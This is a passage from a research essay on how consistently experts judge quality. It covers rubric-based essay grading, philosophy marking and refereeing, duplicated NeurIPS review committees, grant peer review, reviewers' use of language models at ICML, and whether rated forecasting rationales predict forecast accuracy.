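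Pfister replies that fairness requires objective criteria, which every student knows and every rater applies. Clarifying a criterion also doesn't require dropping it. Pfister proposes keeping originality, for example, but defining it as developing one's own thoughts instead of repeating course material. Pfister would remove persuasiveness, however, because a bad argument can persuade and a good one can fail to. Narrowing the rubric in this way should improve validity as well as agreement.

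Whether it helps to drop a contested quality from the rubric depends partly on the number of raters. Suppose that rigour and originality are unrelated and matter equally, and that two raters' scores correlate at 0.7 for rigour but only 0.2 for originality. With one rater, the sum of the two scores correlates at 0.56 with true overall quality, slightly below the 0.59 for rigour alone. Dropping originality loses no accuracy here because one rater's originality score is mostly noise. With ten raters, the sum reaches 0.90, while rigour alone reaches only 0.69. The critics' objection is therefore much stronger against a project with many raters. This calculation assumes that disagreements about originality are errors. If they reflect different schools of thought, adding raters will produce a steadier compromise between the schools, which isn't necessarily a better measure of originality.

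Graders can compare texts instead of marking them against a rubric, but Ofqual's *Opportunities for improving quality of marking* reports that marking, paired comparison and rank ordering gave very similar rank orders.

The wording of a rubric can cause graders to disagree. Peregrine Global Services, which sells a critical thinking test to business schools, collected 50 student answers in each of five subjects, including ethics. In each subject, 10 or 11 faculty raters scored the answers from 0 to 4 on the same five-criterion rubric. Two Peregrine employees describe the results in *Scoring Students' Critical Thinking at Scale* (2026), a sponsored article published by AACSB, which accredits business schools. In several subjects, agreement was weakest on one criterion, which covered identifying assumptions, recognising biases, exploring other perspectives and addressing ethical considerations.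 A student can do two of these well and ignore the others, so raters had to decide for themselves how much each was worth. Peregrine has since rewritten the criterion.

The article also says that an AI judge agreed with the raters at least as well as they agreed with one another. That is a weak standard, and the article gives no kappa values, so readers can't tell how well the raters agreed in ethics or any other subject. When 13 institutions later used the judge, faculty left 90–92% of its scores unchanged. That figure is hard to interpret as agreement, because faculty saw the judge's score before deciding, and some programmes review only a selection of answers.

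### Philosophy exams and essays

There seems to be no published study in which several philosophers independently graded a large set of philosophy essays, and the available evidence is either indirect or very small. Philosophers often say they can agree about the quality of an argument while disagreeing about its conclusion. Pfister quotes the philosopher Jim Pryor, who tells students that their graders may not agree on the right conclusion but "will have no trouble agreeing" about whether they argued for it well. If Pryor is right, philosophical reasoning should be fairly easy to rate reliably.

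Ofqual's data come closest in size. They cover 19 widely taken school subjects, including religious studies but not philosophy. Some religious studies courses cover arguments about God's existence and theories of ethics. Rhead and colleagues found that raters' exact agreement on six-mark answers in seven subjects, including religious studies, was broadly within the 46–75% reported in other countries. They also estimated how likely a student was to receive the grade that the senior examiners' marks would have produced. HEPI's *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. That's the good news…* (2019), from a British higher-education think tank, gives this probability as about 66% for religious studies, 56% for history, 74% for economics and 96% for mathematics.

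HEPI calls the remaining 34% of religious studies grades "wrong". Rhead and colleagues are more cautious, pointing out that an answer may have several legitimate marks although the exam boards' systems record only one. Counting the others as correct would raise the figures. They also accept that a definitive mark may be mistaken when most raters choose a different one. Two subjects with equally consistent raters can get different figures if one has wider grade boundaries. For every qualification they studied, though, the chance of receiving the definitive grade or an adjacent one was above 95%.

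In the best-known test of how far graders agree on a philosophy essay, *Times Higher Education* sent one first-year essay on Descartes' arguments for separating mind from body to ten British philosophy lecturers (Attwood, 2008, *Judgment calls*). The lecturers used their own departments' marking conventions and knew little about the course. Eight gave it marks between 53 and 66 out of 100, with a mean of 59.5 and a standard deviation of 4. Upper-second marks start at 60, so five of these eight put the essay in that class and three put it in the lower second. A ninth gave it 17 out of 20, or 85%, but described it as a good upper second, so was apparently using a different scale.

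The tenth rater gave it 0, having noticed that the student had closely paraphrased a common textbook without adequate references, which nobody else had spotted. Averaging would have treated the most observant rater's mark as an outlier. The gap came from a dispute over standards as well as an oversight. After the paraphrasing was pointed out, one lecturer agreed that zero was correct under their university's rules, while another thought it too harsh for a first-year student who had cited the book elsewhere in the essay.

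Some lecturers who gave the essay similar marks assessed its reasoning differently, so the comments don't entirely support one lecturer's conclusion that they showed "a robust consensus" about its strengths and weaknesses. The lecturer who gave 66 thought the essay explained Descartes' arguments nicely, but one who gave 60 complained that it often reported his claims inaccurately. Another, who gave 63, praised the student's objections, while a colleague who gave 60 thought the student had missed the chance to evaluate the arguments critically.

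Reliability also can't be estimated from a single essay, because it depends on how much essays differ in quality. When Newstead and Dennis (1994) gave six psychology essays to 14 experienced examiners, the marks for one essay ranged from 50 to 85, so close agreement on a single essay may be luck.

### Philosophy referees

Journals could supply much better data, since they regularly ask two experts to assess the same paper. But research on peer review has mostly excluded philosophy, and few journals keep the necessary records. When Daily Nous' *A Little Rough Data About Journal Refereeing in Philosophy* (2022) collected refereeing figures from 20 journals, almost all had to produce the data specially, and many other editors judged this impossible or too much work. There seems to be no good estimate of how much philosophy referees agree.

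Referees who reject most papers could make matching recommendations a high percentage of the time by chance alone. Katzav and Vaesen (2017), in *Pluralism and Peer Review in Philosophy*, calculate that the journals answering one survey rejected an average of 88.3% of submissions in 2013. Two referees who each rejected that share at random would agree 79% of the time. Editors turn many papers away before any referee sees them, so referees probably reject a smaller share and agree less often by chance, but a useful study would still have to correct for chance agreement.

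Agreement also depends on who the referees are. Katzav and Vaesen argue that philosophy journals have favoured some approaches over others. An editor who chose referees who all shared one approach might see high agreement, for the same reason that raters from one of Diederich's schools would agree. Low agreement would not by itself show that refereeing is arbitrary. Lee, in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review*, argues that expert reviewers can reasonably differ over how to interpret and apply shared criteria, and that reliability figures don't distinguish these differences from arbitrary ones.

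### Which qualities of an argument do experts agree about?

Researchers who build software to analyse arguments have collected the detailed ratings that philosophy lacks, although their material is much simpler. The Dagstuhl corpus contains 304 short arguments from online debates on questions such as whether television is better than books. Three experts (two postdoctoral researchers and a PhD student) rated each argument as low, medium or high on 15 qualities. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024) later had 108 undergraduates rate the arguments using simplified definitions. Krippendorff's alpha over all 15 qualities was 0.40 for the experts and 0.37 for the students.

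The taxonomy has three main branches. An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient for its conclusion. It is effective if it persuades its audience, and reasonable if it helps resolve the issue in a way the audience should accept. The table shows some of the qualities the experts agreed on most and least.

| Quality | Experts' alpha | Students' alpha | Arguments all three experts rated identically |
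|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonableness | 0.45 | 0.35 | 41% |
| Overall quality | 0.44 | 0.41 | 44% |
| Local relevance (of the premises) | 0.41 | 0.36 | 33% |
| Cogency | 0.38 | 0.38 | 40% |
| Clarity | 0.25 | 0.27 | 29% |
| Emotional appeal | 0.21 | 0.35 | 43% |
| Appropriateness (of the style) | 0.17 | 0.39 | 17% |
| Global sufficiency (answering likely objections) | 0.17 | 0.27 | 45% |

Appropriateness and global sufficiency share the lowest expert alpha, but probably for different reasons. The experts gave identical appropriateness ratings to only 17% of the arguments, so they did disagree about style. They gave identical global sufficiency ratings to 45%, the highest share for any quality. Short online comments rarely answer objections, so the experts probably rated most of them low on global sufficiency. That would produce many matches by chance, which alpha discounts, and leave few arguments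 that do answer objections, on which the experts could show agreement beyond chance. Longer texts that try to answer objections might produce a higher alpha for global sufficiency.

The experts also agreed more on broad qualities than on most of their components. Alpha was 0.33 for effectiveness but between 0.17 and 0.26 for each of its five components, which include clarity and emotional appeal. The low agreement on clarity is especially surprising, since it sounds like one of the easier qualities to judge. These results are the opposite of what rubric designers often hope for when they divide a vague judgement into precise ones. Raters may share a general impression of merit, like the common core in Diederich's study, but attribute it to different features.

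If we treat alpha as a rough estimate of one expert's reliability, the average of the three experts' ratings has a reliability of about 0.70 for overall quality, and a perfect judge's ratings would correlate with that average at about 0.84. For appropriateness, the reliability is about 0.38 and a perfect judge's correlation would be about 0.62. A developer who required the same correlation for every quality would therefore penalize a judge for noise in some of the experts' ratings.

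The students' alpha was nearly as high as the experts', but two groups can each agree internally while rewarding different things, so this doesn't show that expertise adds little. The students also worked from easier definitions, which could explain their higher agreement on appropriateness, 0.39 against the experts' 0.17. Self-consistency is an even weaker sign of quality, because it only compares a rater with itself. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues had the language model PaLM 2 rate the same items several times, and its ratings matched almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.98 to 0.99 when it didn't have to explain them.

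### How stable is one philosopher's verdict?

Low agreement between experts could also come from individual experts changing their minds for no good reason. The lecturer who gave the Descartes essay zero told Attwood that a mark can start at 63 and drop to 58, and then a single paragraph can look like a 70. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested for a related instability by giving professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics pairs of moral scenarios in different orders.

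One pair comes from the trolley problem. In one case, someone pushes a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five people. In the other, someone saves the five by switching the trolley to a track where it will kill one person. People often judge pushing to be worse, but those who read about pushing first were more likely to rate the two acts as morally equivalent. Philosophers' verdicts shifted about as much as other people's. The order also influenced whether philosophers later endorsed related general principles, such as the doctrine of double effect, which says that harm used as a means is harder to justify than harm foreseen as a side effect.

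In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether philosophers show these effects because they answer too quickly. They made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case. The delay did not reduce the effects. Philosophers who said they specialised in the issue, or that they already had a stable opinion about it, were no less susceptible.

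These results are a problem for the expertise defence, which holds that trained philosophers attend more carefully to the details of a thought experiment, so experiments on untrained people don't discredit philosophers' verdicts. Timothy Williamson defended this view in *Philosophical Expertise and the Burden of Proof* (2011). Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested trained philosophers and found that their training did not protect them from bias. Horvath and Wiegmann later found slightly more support for the defence in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022). They tested five known biases and found that expert ethicists were subject to some of them but had a slight advantage over laypeople in some cases.

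Defenders can also say that reading one case may give good reason to reconsider another, since someone who has just condemned pushing may rightly wonder whether flipping the switch is any better. But everyone in the experiment eventually read both cases, so good reasons should have led the two groups to similar final views.

A better defence is that philosophers are skilled mainly at evaluating arguments, and nobody in these experiments graded one. A philosopher may be unsure whether pushing is worse than switching and still reliably notice when an argument about it begs the question. The shift in philosophers' endorsement of general principles weakens this defence somewhat without refuting it, since they are supposed to accept principles because of arguments. A direct test would have philosophers score the same arguments twice, months apart and in a different order.

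In the meantime, a project can give each rater the texts in a different random order, as Holmes and colleagues did with their exam scripts. Any order effects then differ from rater to rater, and averaging reduces them. If everyone reads the texts in the same order, their scores may all shift in the same direction. Averaging would not remove that error, and the shared shift could even make the raters agree more.

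## How consistent is expert peer review?

Philosophy has little data on how far referees agree, but machine learning has plenty. Researchers in that field publish mainly at conferences, which review thousands of full papers a year. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the leading conferences, had two independent committees review the same papers. Comparing the committees' decisions shows how often a different set of expert reviewers would reach the same verdict.

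### Two committees, one paper

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2021 experiment. Almost every paper had at least three reviewers, who scored it from 1 to 10, and an area chair, who led their discussion and recommended a decision. The organisers picked 10% of the papers at random, assigned each of them two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, and split these people at random between two copies of the paper. Committee members didn't know about the experiment, but the papers' authors did and were supposed to answer each set of reviews separately.

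When the reviews came out, 882 duplicated papers were still under consideration. The committees reached opposite decisions on 203 of them, or 23.0%. On average a committee accepted 22.7% of the papers, so two committees accepting papers at random at that rate would have disagreed on 35.1%. Observed agreement was therefore 77.0% and chance agreement 64.9%, which gives a kappa of about 0.34. This is slightly too high, because it treats 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews as agreements. Without them, kappa is about 0.31.

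Of the same 203 papers, one committee rejected 50.6% of those the other accepted, compared with 77.3% if decisions had been random. A rejected paper had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other committee. The 23.0% disagreement rate looks better than the 50.6% only because both committees rejected most of the papers.

Afterwards, the organisers showed area chairs and their supervisors the other committee's reviews and received comments on 99 of the 203 disputed papers. In 48% of the responses, they said the paper was borderline. Another 45% stood by their own committee's decision, and only 7% thought the other committee had been right. Some committees had found an incorrect proof, a methodological flaw or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. Borderline papers therefore explain a lot of the inconsistency but not all of it. On 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous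 but reached different decisions.

### What discussion changed

The correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before the authors replied and the reviewers conferred, and 0.586 afterwards. If discussion had removed many independent errors, the committees' scores would have converged and the correlation would have risen noticeably. The small rise is fairly good evidence that deliberation did little to make the scores more reproducible.

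It is weaker evidence about whether deliberation improved decisions. An area chair can act on a discussion even if no reviewer changes a score, and catching a false proof in a handful of papers would barely affect a correlation across hundreds. For 50 papers, authors commented only on the copy with the higher average score, which may have pushed the two copies' scores apart. Every committee also had the chance to confer, so there was no comparison group without that chance.

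Discussion can also produce agreement that another panel would not share. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) obtained its reliability of zero for funded grant applications by replicating the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), a set of slides about the same project, reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.08 among individual reviewers. After discussion, alpha was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels, slightly worse than chance.

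Restricted range probably accounts for much of the low initial agreement, but it can't explain why agreement rose within panels and not between them, since the applications were the same. Each panel seems to have converged on its own view. Researchers who let their raters confer before measuring agreement would find something like the 0.67 within panels, but they would need to convene another panel to discover the −0.05 between panels.

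### Why agreement was worst at the top

NeurIPS highlights a few accepted papers as "orals" or "spotlights" and presents the rest as posters. One set of committees highlighted 29 of the duplicated papers and the other highlighted 25, but only three papers were highlighted by both. Area chairs also marked decisions that they would have been happy to move up or down a step, so Beygelzimer and colleagues could estimate how a stricter or more lenient conference would have fared.

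| Papers counted as accepted | Average acceptance rate | Share rejected by the other committee | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 88.8% | 0.08 |
| All accepted papers except borderline posters | 16.0% | 63.2% | 0.25 |
| All accepted papers | 22.7% | 50.6% | 0.34 |
| All accepted papers plus borderline rejections | 34.4% | 42.7% | 0.35 |

Much of this decline follows arithmetically from accepting a smaller share of papers. Suppose the two committees' scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.586. If each accepts its top 22.7%, it will reject about 49% of the papers the other accepts, which is close to what happened. If each accepts only its top 3.1%, it will reject about 74% of the other's choices. A paper usually needs luck as well as merit to reach the very top of one committee's list, and it is unlikely to be as lucky with another.

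The actual figure, 88.8%, is worse than the 74% this model predicts, but the numbers are small. The committees shared three highlighted papers, and the model predicts about seven. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that highlights are also chosen on considerations other than reviewers' scores, such as interest to a broad audience, which may be more subjective. Papers highlighted by one committee were rejected by the other almost as often (26 of 54, or 48%) as ordinary posters were (51%).

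The same model limits how closely an AI judge can agree with a committee. If the judge's scores captured exactly what the committees' scores have in common, they would correlate at about 0.77 with one committee's average scores. If the judge accepted the same share of papers as that committee, it would still reject about 37% of the papers the committee accepted.

François (2015), in *Arbitrariness of peer review*, proposed a starker model, in which committees reject every paper that fails basic standards and flip a coin for the rest. With the 2021 figures, the model implies that 54% of papers fail and the others have a roughly even chance of acceptance. François suggested that conferences could make decisions much less arbitrary by accepting nearly every paper above the minimum standard. The last row of the table counts against this. If the model were right, raising the acceptance rate to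 34.4% would have cut the share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected to about 25%, but it was 42.7%. Reviewers evidently disagree about which papers meet the minimum standard as well as which of those are best.

### The 2014 experiment

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit the experiment they ran as chairs of NeurIPS 2014. Two committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%, for a kappa of about 0.33, and each rejected about half of what the other accepted. Each committee accepted only 43 or 44 papers, so the true overlap could be anywhere from 38% to a little over 60%. Submissions grew more than fivefold between the 2014 and 2021 experiments, and many researchers complained that reviewing had become noisier, but the results don't show an increase in noise.

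Cortes and Lawrence also analysed about 6,000 review scores from the whole conference. They divided each score into the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's general generosity, and a remainder specific to that reviewer and that paper. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Generosity accounted for less than a tenth of the variation, so correcting for it would help only a little. Half the remaining variation came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. They call this half "subjective", though it must also include mistakes.

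The subjective share of the variation in scores may be higher than half. Cortes and Lawrence consider their model consistent with the 0.55 correlation between the two committees' average scores. But if half the variation is shared, the correlation between two single reviewers should be 0.50, and the Spearman–Brown formula then gives 0.75 for averages of three reviewers. The observed 0.55 is well below that, so reviewers on the same committee probably had something in common that the other committee lacked, perhaps because they had discussed the paper. Working backwards from 0.55 gives a reliability of about 0.29 for one reviewer.

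### Do better scores predict more citations?

Consistency would matter less if the scores predicted which papers later proved important. Seven years after the conference, Cortes and Lawrence counted citations for all 414 accepted papers and found no detectable relationship with reviewers' quality scores (correlation 0.05, standard error 0.05). Among 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. The correlation was probably lower among accepted papers partly because the committees had chosen them largely for their high scores, which narrowed the range of scores. Even so, one rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

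Grant reviewers face a similar difficulty. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) examined 102,740 funded grants that had scored in the best 20% and found that their scores discriminated poorly between more and less productive projects. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a review of the evidence, scores predicted productivity only for the top 2%, and even that may be because famous scientists attract both higher scores and more citations.

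Citations are a weak test of quality, however. *Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?* (Church, Chandrasekar and colleagues, 2024) observes that the most cited papers often help others make progress by providing a dataset, a software tool or a survey of the field. A paper that settles a question may leave nobody with a reason to cite it. Prestigious venues also attract citations, so the reviewers' decision can influence the outcome that is supposed to test it. The NeurIPS quality score covered technical soundness, clarity, originality and significance, and did not include a forecast of citations. When NeurIPS asked separately whether a paper might have a major impact, the answers correlated with citations at 0.16.

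Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews correlated better with citations, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers confident and also attracts citations. If so, a developer who used citations as ground truth would partly be training a judge to reward clear writing. The lack of correlation between quality scores and citations among accepted papers therefore shows that the scores predict influence poorly, but it barely tests whether they measure sound reasoning.

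### Journals and funding agencies

NeurIPS is not unusually inconsistent. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found an average reliability of 0.34 for a single reviewer and an average kappa of 0.17. That kappa is half the NeurIPS figure, but it measures agreement between individual reviewers, whereas the NeurIPS figure measures agreement between whole committees.

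Larger studies reported lower agreement. Expected reliability was 0.40 for a study of 100 manuscripts and 0.34 for a study of 500, probably because small studies with disappointing results tend to go unpublished. The true average may therefore be below 0.34. Agreement was no better in the natural sciences than in the social sciences, which counts against explaining low agreement by a lack of shared theory. Whether reviewers knew the author's identity made no detectable difference either.

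By contrast, *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* reports, using an alternative to Cohen's kappa, that reviewers for a German journal agreed substantially on acceptance, though not on rejection. Kappa gives low values when most recommendations fall into one category, but this can't fully explain the meta-analysis's results, since the reliability of graded scores was low too.

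Grant reviewing looks much the same when the data include unsuccessful applications. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 89,284 reviews of 24,690 applications to four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, and that of the average review score from 0.50 to 0.65. The funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common threshold for "good" reliability.

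Adjusting scores for how generous each reviewer was would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement was specific to an application or to a pairing of reviewer and application, so it resembles what Kahneman and colleagues call pattern and occasion noise. Training reviewers to be equally strict would therefore do little to reduce it. More thorough reviewing was associated with 6% less disagreement, which is also modest.

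Reviewers can give similar scores and still have low reliability. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, studied 24,897 proposals for European research grants and reported good agreement between raters, whose scores typically differed from their average by 5.4 points out of 100. But in the Norwegian data, the funder whose reviewers differed least, the Foundation Dam, had the lowest reliability. Its applications all received similar scores, so even small differences between reviewers could change how the applications ranked.

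### Could the disagreement be legitimate?

Researchers who treat low reliability as evidence against peer review usually assume that each paper has a single quality that every competent reviewer is trying to measure. Lee rejects this assumption, partly because editors may deliberately choose reviewers with different expertise. If a statistician finds a paper's analysis weak and a specialist finds its question important, their scores will differ even though their judgments don't conflict. An editor who chose two statisticians would get more agreement but learn less about the paper.

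Lee's other reason comes from Kuhn's account of theory choice. Reviewers who all value novelty, soundness and significance can still interpret these criteria differently when they judge a particular paper. In medicine, novelty often means that a new treatment beats the standard one, whereas social scientists tend to look for a new effect. Reviewers within one field can also disagree about which aspects of a paper matter most. Lee cites a study of more than 400 reviews of 153 psychology manuscripts, in which two reviewers of the same manuscript rarely made the same criticism. They mostly wrote about different aspects of the work and did not contradict each other.

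Reviewers disagree even when they score each criterion separately, so they don't differ only in how much weight they give each one. In the studies Lee collects, single-reviewer reliability was between 0.12 and 0.28 for criteria such as significance, originality and research design. Lee takes this as support for the view that reviewers interpret the criteria differently, which is reasonable, but careless scoring would produce the same low figures. Reviewers also differ in how they convert criticisms into scores. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, reports that Pier's team found that how far a given number of weaknesses lowered a score was consistent for each reviewer but varied between reviewers.

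Lee's argument suggests that agreement between editors is a better test than agreement between reviewers. Reviewers who are meant to complement one another need not give similar scores, but editors who have heard from all of them should reach similar decisions. In 2012 Lee found almost no research on whether editors do. The duplicated committees at NeurIPS come close to testing this, since each area chair read several reviews and led a discussion before recommending a decision. The result counts against the hope that pooling reviewers' expertise makes decisions consistent. Kappa between the committees was only 0.34, roughly what averaging three journal reviewers' scores would achieve whatever the cause of their disagreement.

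The test is imperfect because the organisers split the reviewers at random. One copy of a paper may have gone mostly to theorists and the other mostly to experimentalists, so area chairs didn't always have the balanced panel that Lee has in mind. Lee also expects editors themselves to interpret criteria differently, which would mean that two area chairs could reach opposite decisions without either making a mistake. Some evidence supports this view. In nearly half of their responses, area chairs and their supervisors stood by the original decision after seeing the other committee's reviews. In a survey of people who had submitted papers to the same conference, co-authors disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better, although they presumably understood both. In the Norwegian data, specialists disagreed roughly 15% more than general panel members, though they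 may have received harder applications.

Other disagreements involve mistakes by any standard, such as a committee overlooking a false proof. Nobody has measured how many of the 203 split decisions came from oversights and how many from differences in values, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the disagreement is legitimate. Lee accepts that even with reasonable disagreement, a paper's fate depends on the "luck of the reviewer draw", and cites a 1981 study in which new reviewers would have reversed about a quarter of the US National Science Foundation's funding decisions.

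Higher agreement among reviewers isn't always an improvement. Cortes and Lawrence argue that if reviewers are bound to make some errors, it may be better for the errors to vary, so that no type of paper faces the same prejudice every time.

### Reviewing with language models

Many reviewers now use language models, which could change their scores and how much they agree. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on this at ICML 2026, another leading machine learning conference, which received more than 24,000 submissions. One policy banned reviewers from using language models. The other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge papers or draft reviews. Among the papers whose authors would accept either policy, the organisers randomly moved 1,686 to the ban and left 15,191 under the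 permissive policy.

Acceptance rates were 27.0% under the ban and 26.5% under the permissive policy, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a scale from 1 to 6. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer. The researchers also randomly assigned some reviewers to each policy and compared their scores on the 940 papers that had reviewers from both groups. The average difference was 0.002 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.067 to 0.071.

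These results rule out all but a very small effect of the policy on average scores. They are weaker evidence about the effect of language models themselves, because many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, compared with 91.5% under the permissive policy, and 36.5% of the permissive group reported at least one forbidden use. The policy still changed behaviour. An AI-text detector classified 48% of reviews from the reviewers randomly assigned to the ban as human-written, compared with 35% for those assigned to the permissive policy.

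The experiment didn't measure agreement between reviewers, and average scores can stay the same while agreement rises or falls. The spread of papers' average scores gives indirect evidence. If language models had led reviewers of the same paper to give more similar scores, and individual scores had varied as much overall, that spread would have been wider under the permissive policy. The standard deviation was 0.74 under the ban and 0.72 under the permissive policy, so there is no sign that language models made reviewers agree more.

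## Do highly rated forecasting rationales go with accurate forecasts?

Reviewers' scores at NeurIPS barely predicted how often accepted papers were cited, but citations are a poor measure of sound reasoning, so this is little evidence about the scores' validity. Forecasting tournaments offer a better test. Forecasters estimate the probability of a future event and write a rationale explaining their estimate. Other people rate the rationale before anyone knows the outcome. Once the outcome is known, researchers can check whether highly rated rationales came with accurate forecasts.

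Philosophical arguments can never be checked against an outcome. Some forecasts can't either, so researchers need substitutes such as reciprocal scoring, in which people predict a skilled group's forecasts.

### The accuracy of a forecast and of a forecaster

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

A forecast's score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

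Because some questions are much harder than others, *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares each forecast with the median of the 11 forecasts just before it. It subtracts the forecaster's Brier score from the median's, so a positive result means the forecaster was more accurate than the median.

A single result is still very noisy. Suppose an event really has an 80% chance, the crowd says 60%, and one forecaster correctly says 80%. If the event happens, the forecaster beats the crowd by 0.12. If it doesn't, the forecaster loses by 0.28. The better forecaster loses one time in five. The forecaster's average advantage is 0.04, but the standard deviation of a single result is 0.16. Over 100 independent questions like this one, the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.016, and the advantage becomes clear.

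Karvetski and colleagues therefore also measure each forecaster's accuracy by comparing their Brier score with other people's scores on the same question, then averaging the results over a season. This measure covers the whole time a question is open, so it rewards people who update their forecasts as news arrives. The measure for single forecasts covers only the first forecast a person explained.

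### How forecasters rated one another's rationales

One large set of ratings comes from the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament, which a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. In the final season, the organisers showed selected rationales as "tips" to forecasters on a parallel platform who had already made forecasts on the same questions. These forecasters rated the tips' usefulness from 1 to 5. Their rubric referred to CHAMPS KNOW, a checklist from the tournament's training materials that includes looking for similar past cases, adjusting to new evidence and considering unlikely but important events.

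Karvetski and colleagues analysed 58,104 ratings of 5,190 rationales, each with at least three ratings. Pairs of raters who had rated at least 100 of the same rationales had an average kappa of 0.24 and an average correlation of 0.33. Diederich's essay raters agreed about as well without a shared rubric. When Karvetski and colleagues reduced the ratings to high or low, raters agreed 68.6% of the time, but the average kappa of 0.12 implies that they would have agreed about 64% of the time by chance.

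A rationale's average rating correlated at only 0.07 with the accuracy of its forecast. Ratings correlated at 0.62 with the square root of the rationale's word count, but length was almost uncorrelated with accuracy on these forecasts (−0.03).

### Could noise explain the low correlation?

Disagreement between raters can't explain why the ratings correlate so weakly with accuracy. Each rationale had about 11 ratings, and with a correlation of 0.33 between raters, the Spearman–Brown formula gives their average a reliability of about 0.85. Correcting for the remaining noise means dividing the correlation with accuracy by the square root of 0.85, which raises it only from 0.07 to 0.08.

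This estimate is rough, because some rationales had far fewer ratings than others and the 0.33 comes from the most active raters. But the conclusion would hold even if every rationale had received only three ratings. Reliability would then be about 0.60, and the corrected correlation would still be only 0.09. The raters were responding to something in common, but it had little to do with whether the forecast beat the crowd.

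Noise in the outcomes matters more. In the same tournament, forecasters' accuracy in one season correlated at 0.70 with their accuracy in the next, after an adjustment for how many questions they answered. But a season's accuracy correlated at only 0.13 with the accuracy of their single forecasts. Compared with that, the 0.07 correlation for strangers' ratings of one short rationale is less weak than it looks.

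The ratings tracked accuracy much more closely when averaged for each forecaster. Among 141 people with at least ten rated rationales each, the average rating correlated with accuracy at 0.40. Averaging over many questions removes much of the luck, so we would expect some of this increase if raters could recognise good reasoning. But they may also have been recognising effort. People who wrote longer rationales were somewhat more accurate over a season (a correlation of 0.24 in the full ACE data), although longer rationales did not go with better single forecasts. A diligent forecaster may write more and also update more often, which improves accuracy on the season-long measure. The 0.40 correlation therefore suggests that ratings help to identify good forecasters, but it is weaker evidence that raters can tell a good argument from a bad one.

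### Sixty markers of good and bad reasoning

Outcome noise limits how well anything can predict the accuracy of the same forecasts, so comparing the ratings with another predictor is a fairer way to assess them. Karvetski and colleagues built one from sixty Explanation Quality Markers, short descriptions of habits of reasoning. For example, "Statistical Reasoning" means using past occurrences or data to inform the forecast, and "Simplification Bias" means reducing a complex situation to a simplistic view. They predicted in advance whether each marker would go with higher accuracy, lower accuracy or neither.

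GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then scored every rationale on all sixty markers, with 0 for no evidence of the marker, 1 for some and 2 for clear evidence. It received the question, the rules for resolving it, the date, the forecaster's probability and the rationale. One forecaster, for example, gave a 2% chance that six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 1 January 2014. The forecaster wrote on 20 December that time was running out and that Kim Jong Un hadn't signalled any willingness to discuss nuclear weapons. One marker, "Timing", covers whether the forecaster took account of the time left, and another covers whether the probability fits the reasons given for it.

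To combine these scores into a single number, Karvetski and colleagues used LASSO, a regression that gives each marker a weight and sets many weights to zero. They dropped ten markers that almost never appeared and fitted the weights to the accuracy of past forecasts. A rationale's composite score is the accuracy that the fitted formula predicts for it. For the comparison with human ratings, they fitted the formula to the first three seasons and applied it to the fourth, so the fitting used none of the outcomes being predicted.

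On the 5,190 rated rationales, the composite score correlated with accuracy at 0.23, compared with 0.07 for the human ratings. Outcome noise was the same for both, so it can't explain the gap. Across all 55,463 rationales in the main sample, the correlation was 0.19 for the markers and 0.06 for a similar formula based on older text-analysis software. Of the 23 markers clearly related to the accuracy of single forecasts, 21 were related in the expected direction.

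The comparison with human raters is unfair, however, partly because the raters saw only the rationale, whereas the model also saw the probability. The largest positive weight in the main formula went to the marker for a probability that fits its rationale, which nobody can judge without seeing the probability. The largest negative weight went to "Extreme Confidence", which is also easier to recognise next to a forecast of 1% or 99%. None of the alternative prompts that Karvetski and colleagues tested removed the probability, so we don't know how well the markers would do with the rationale alone.

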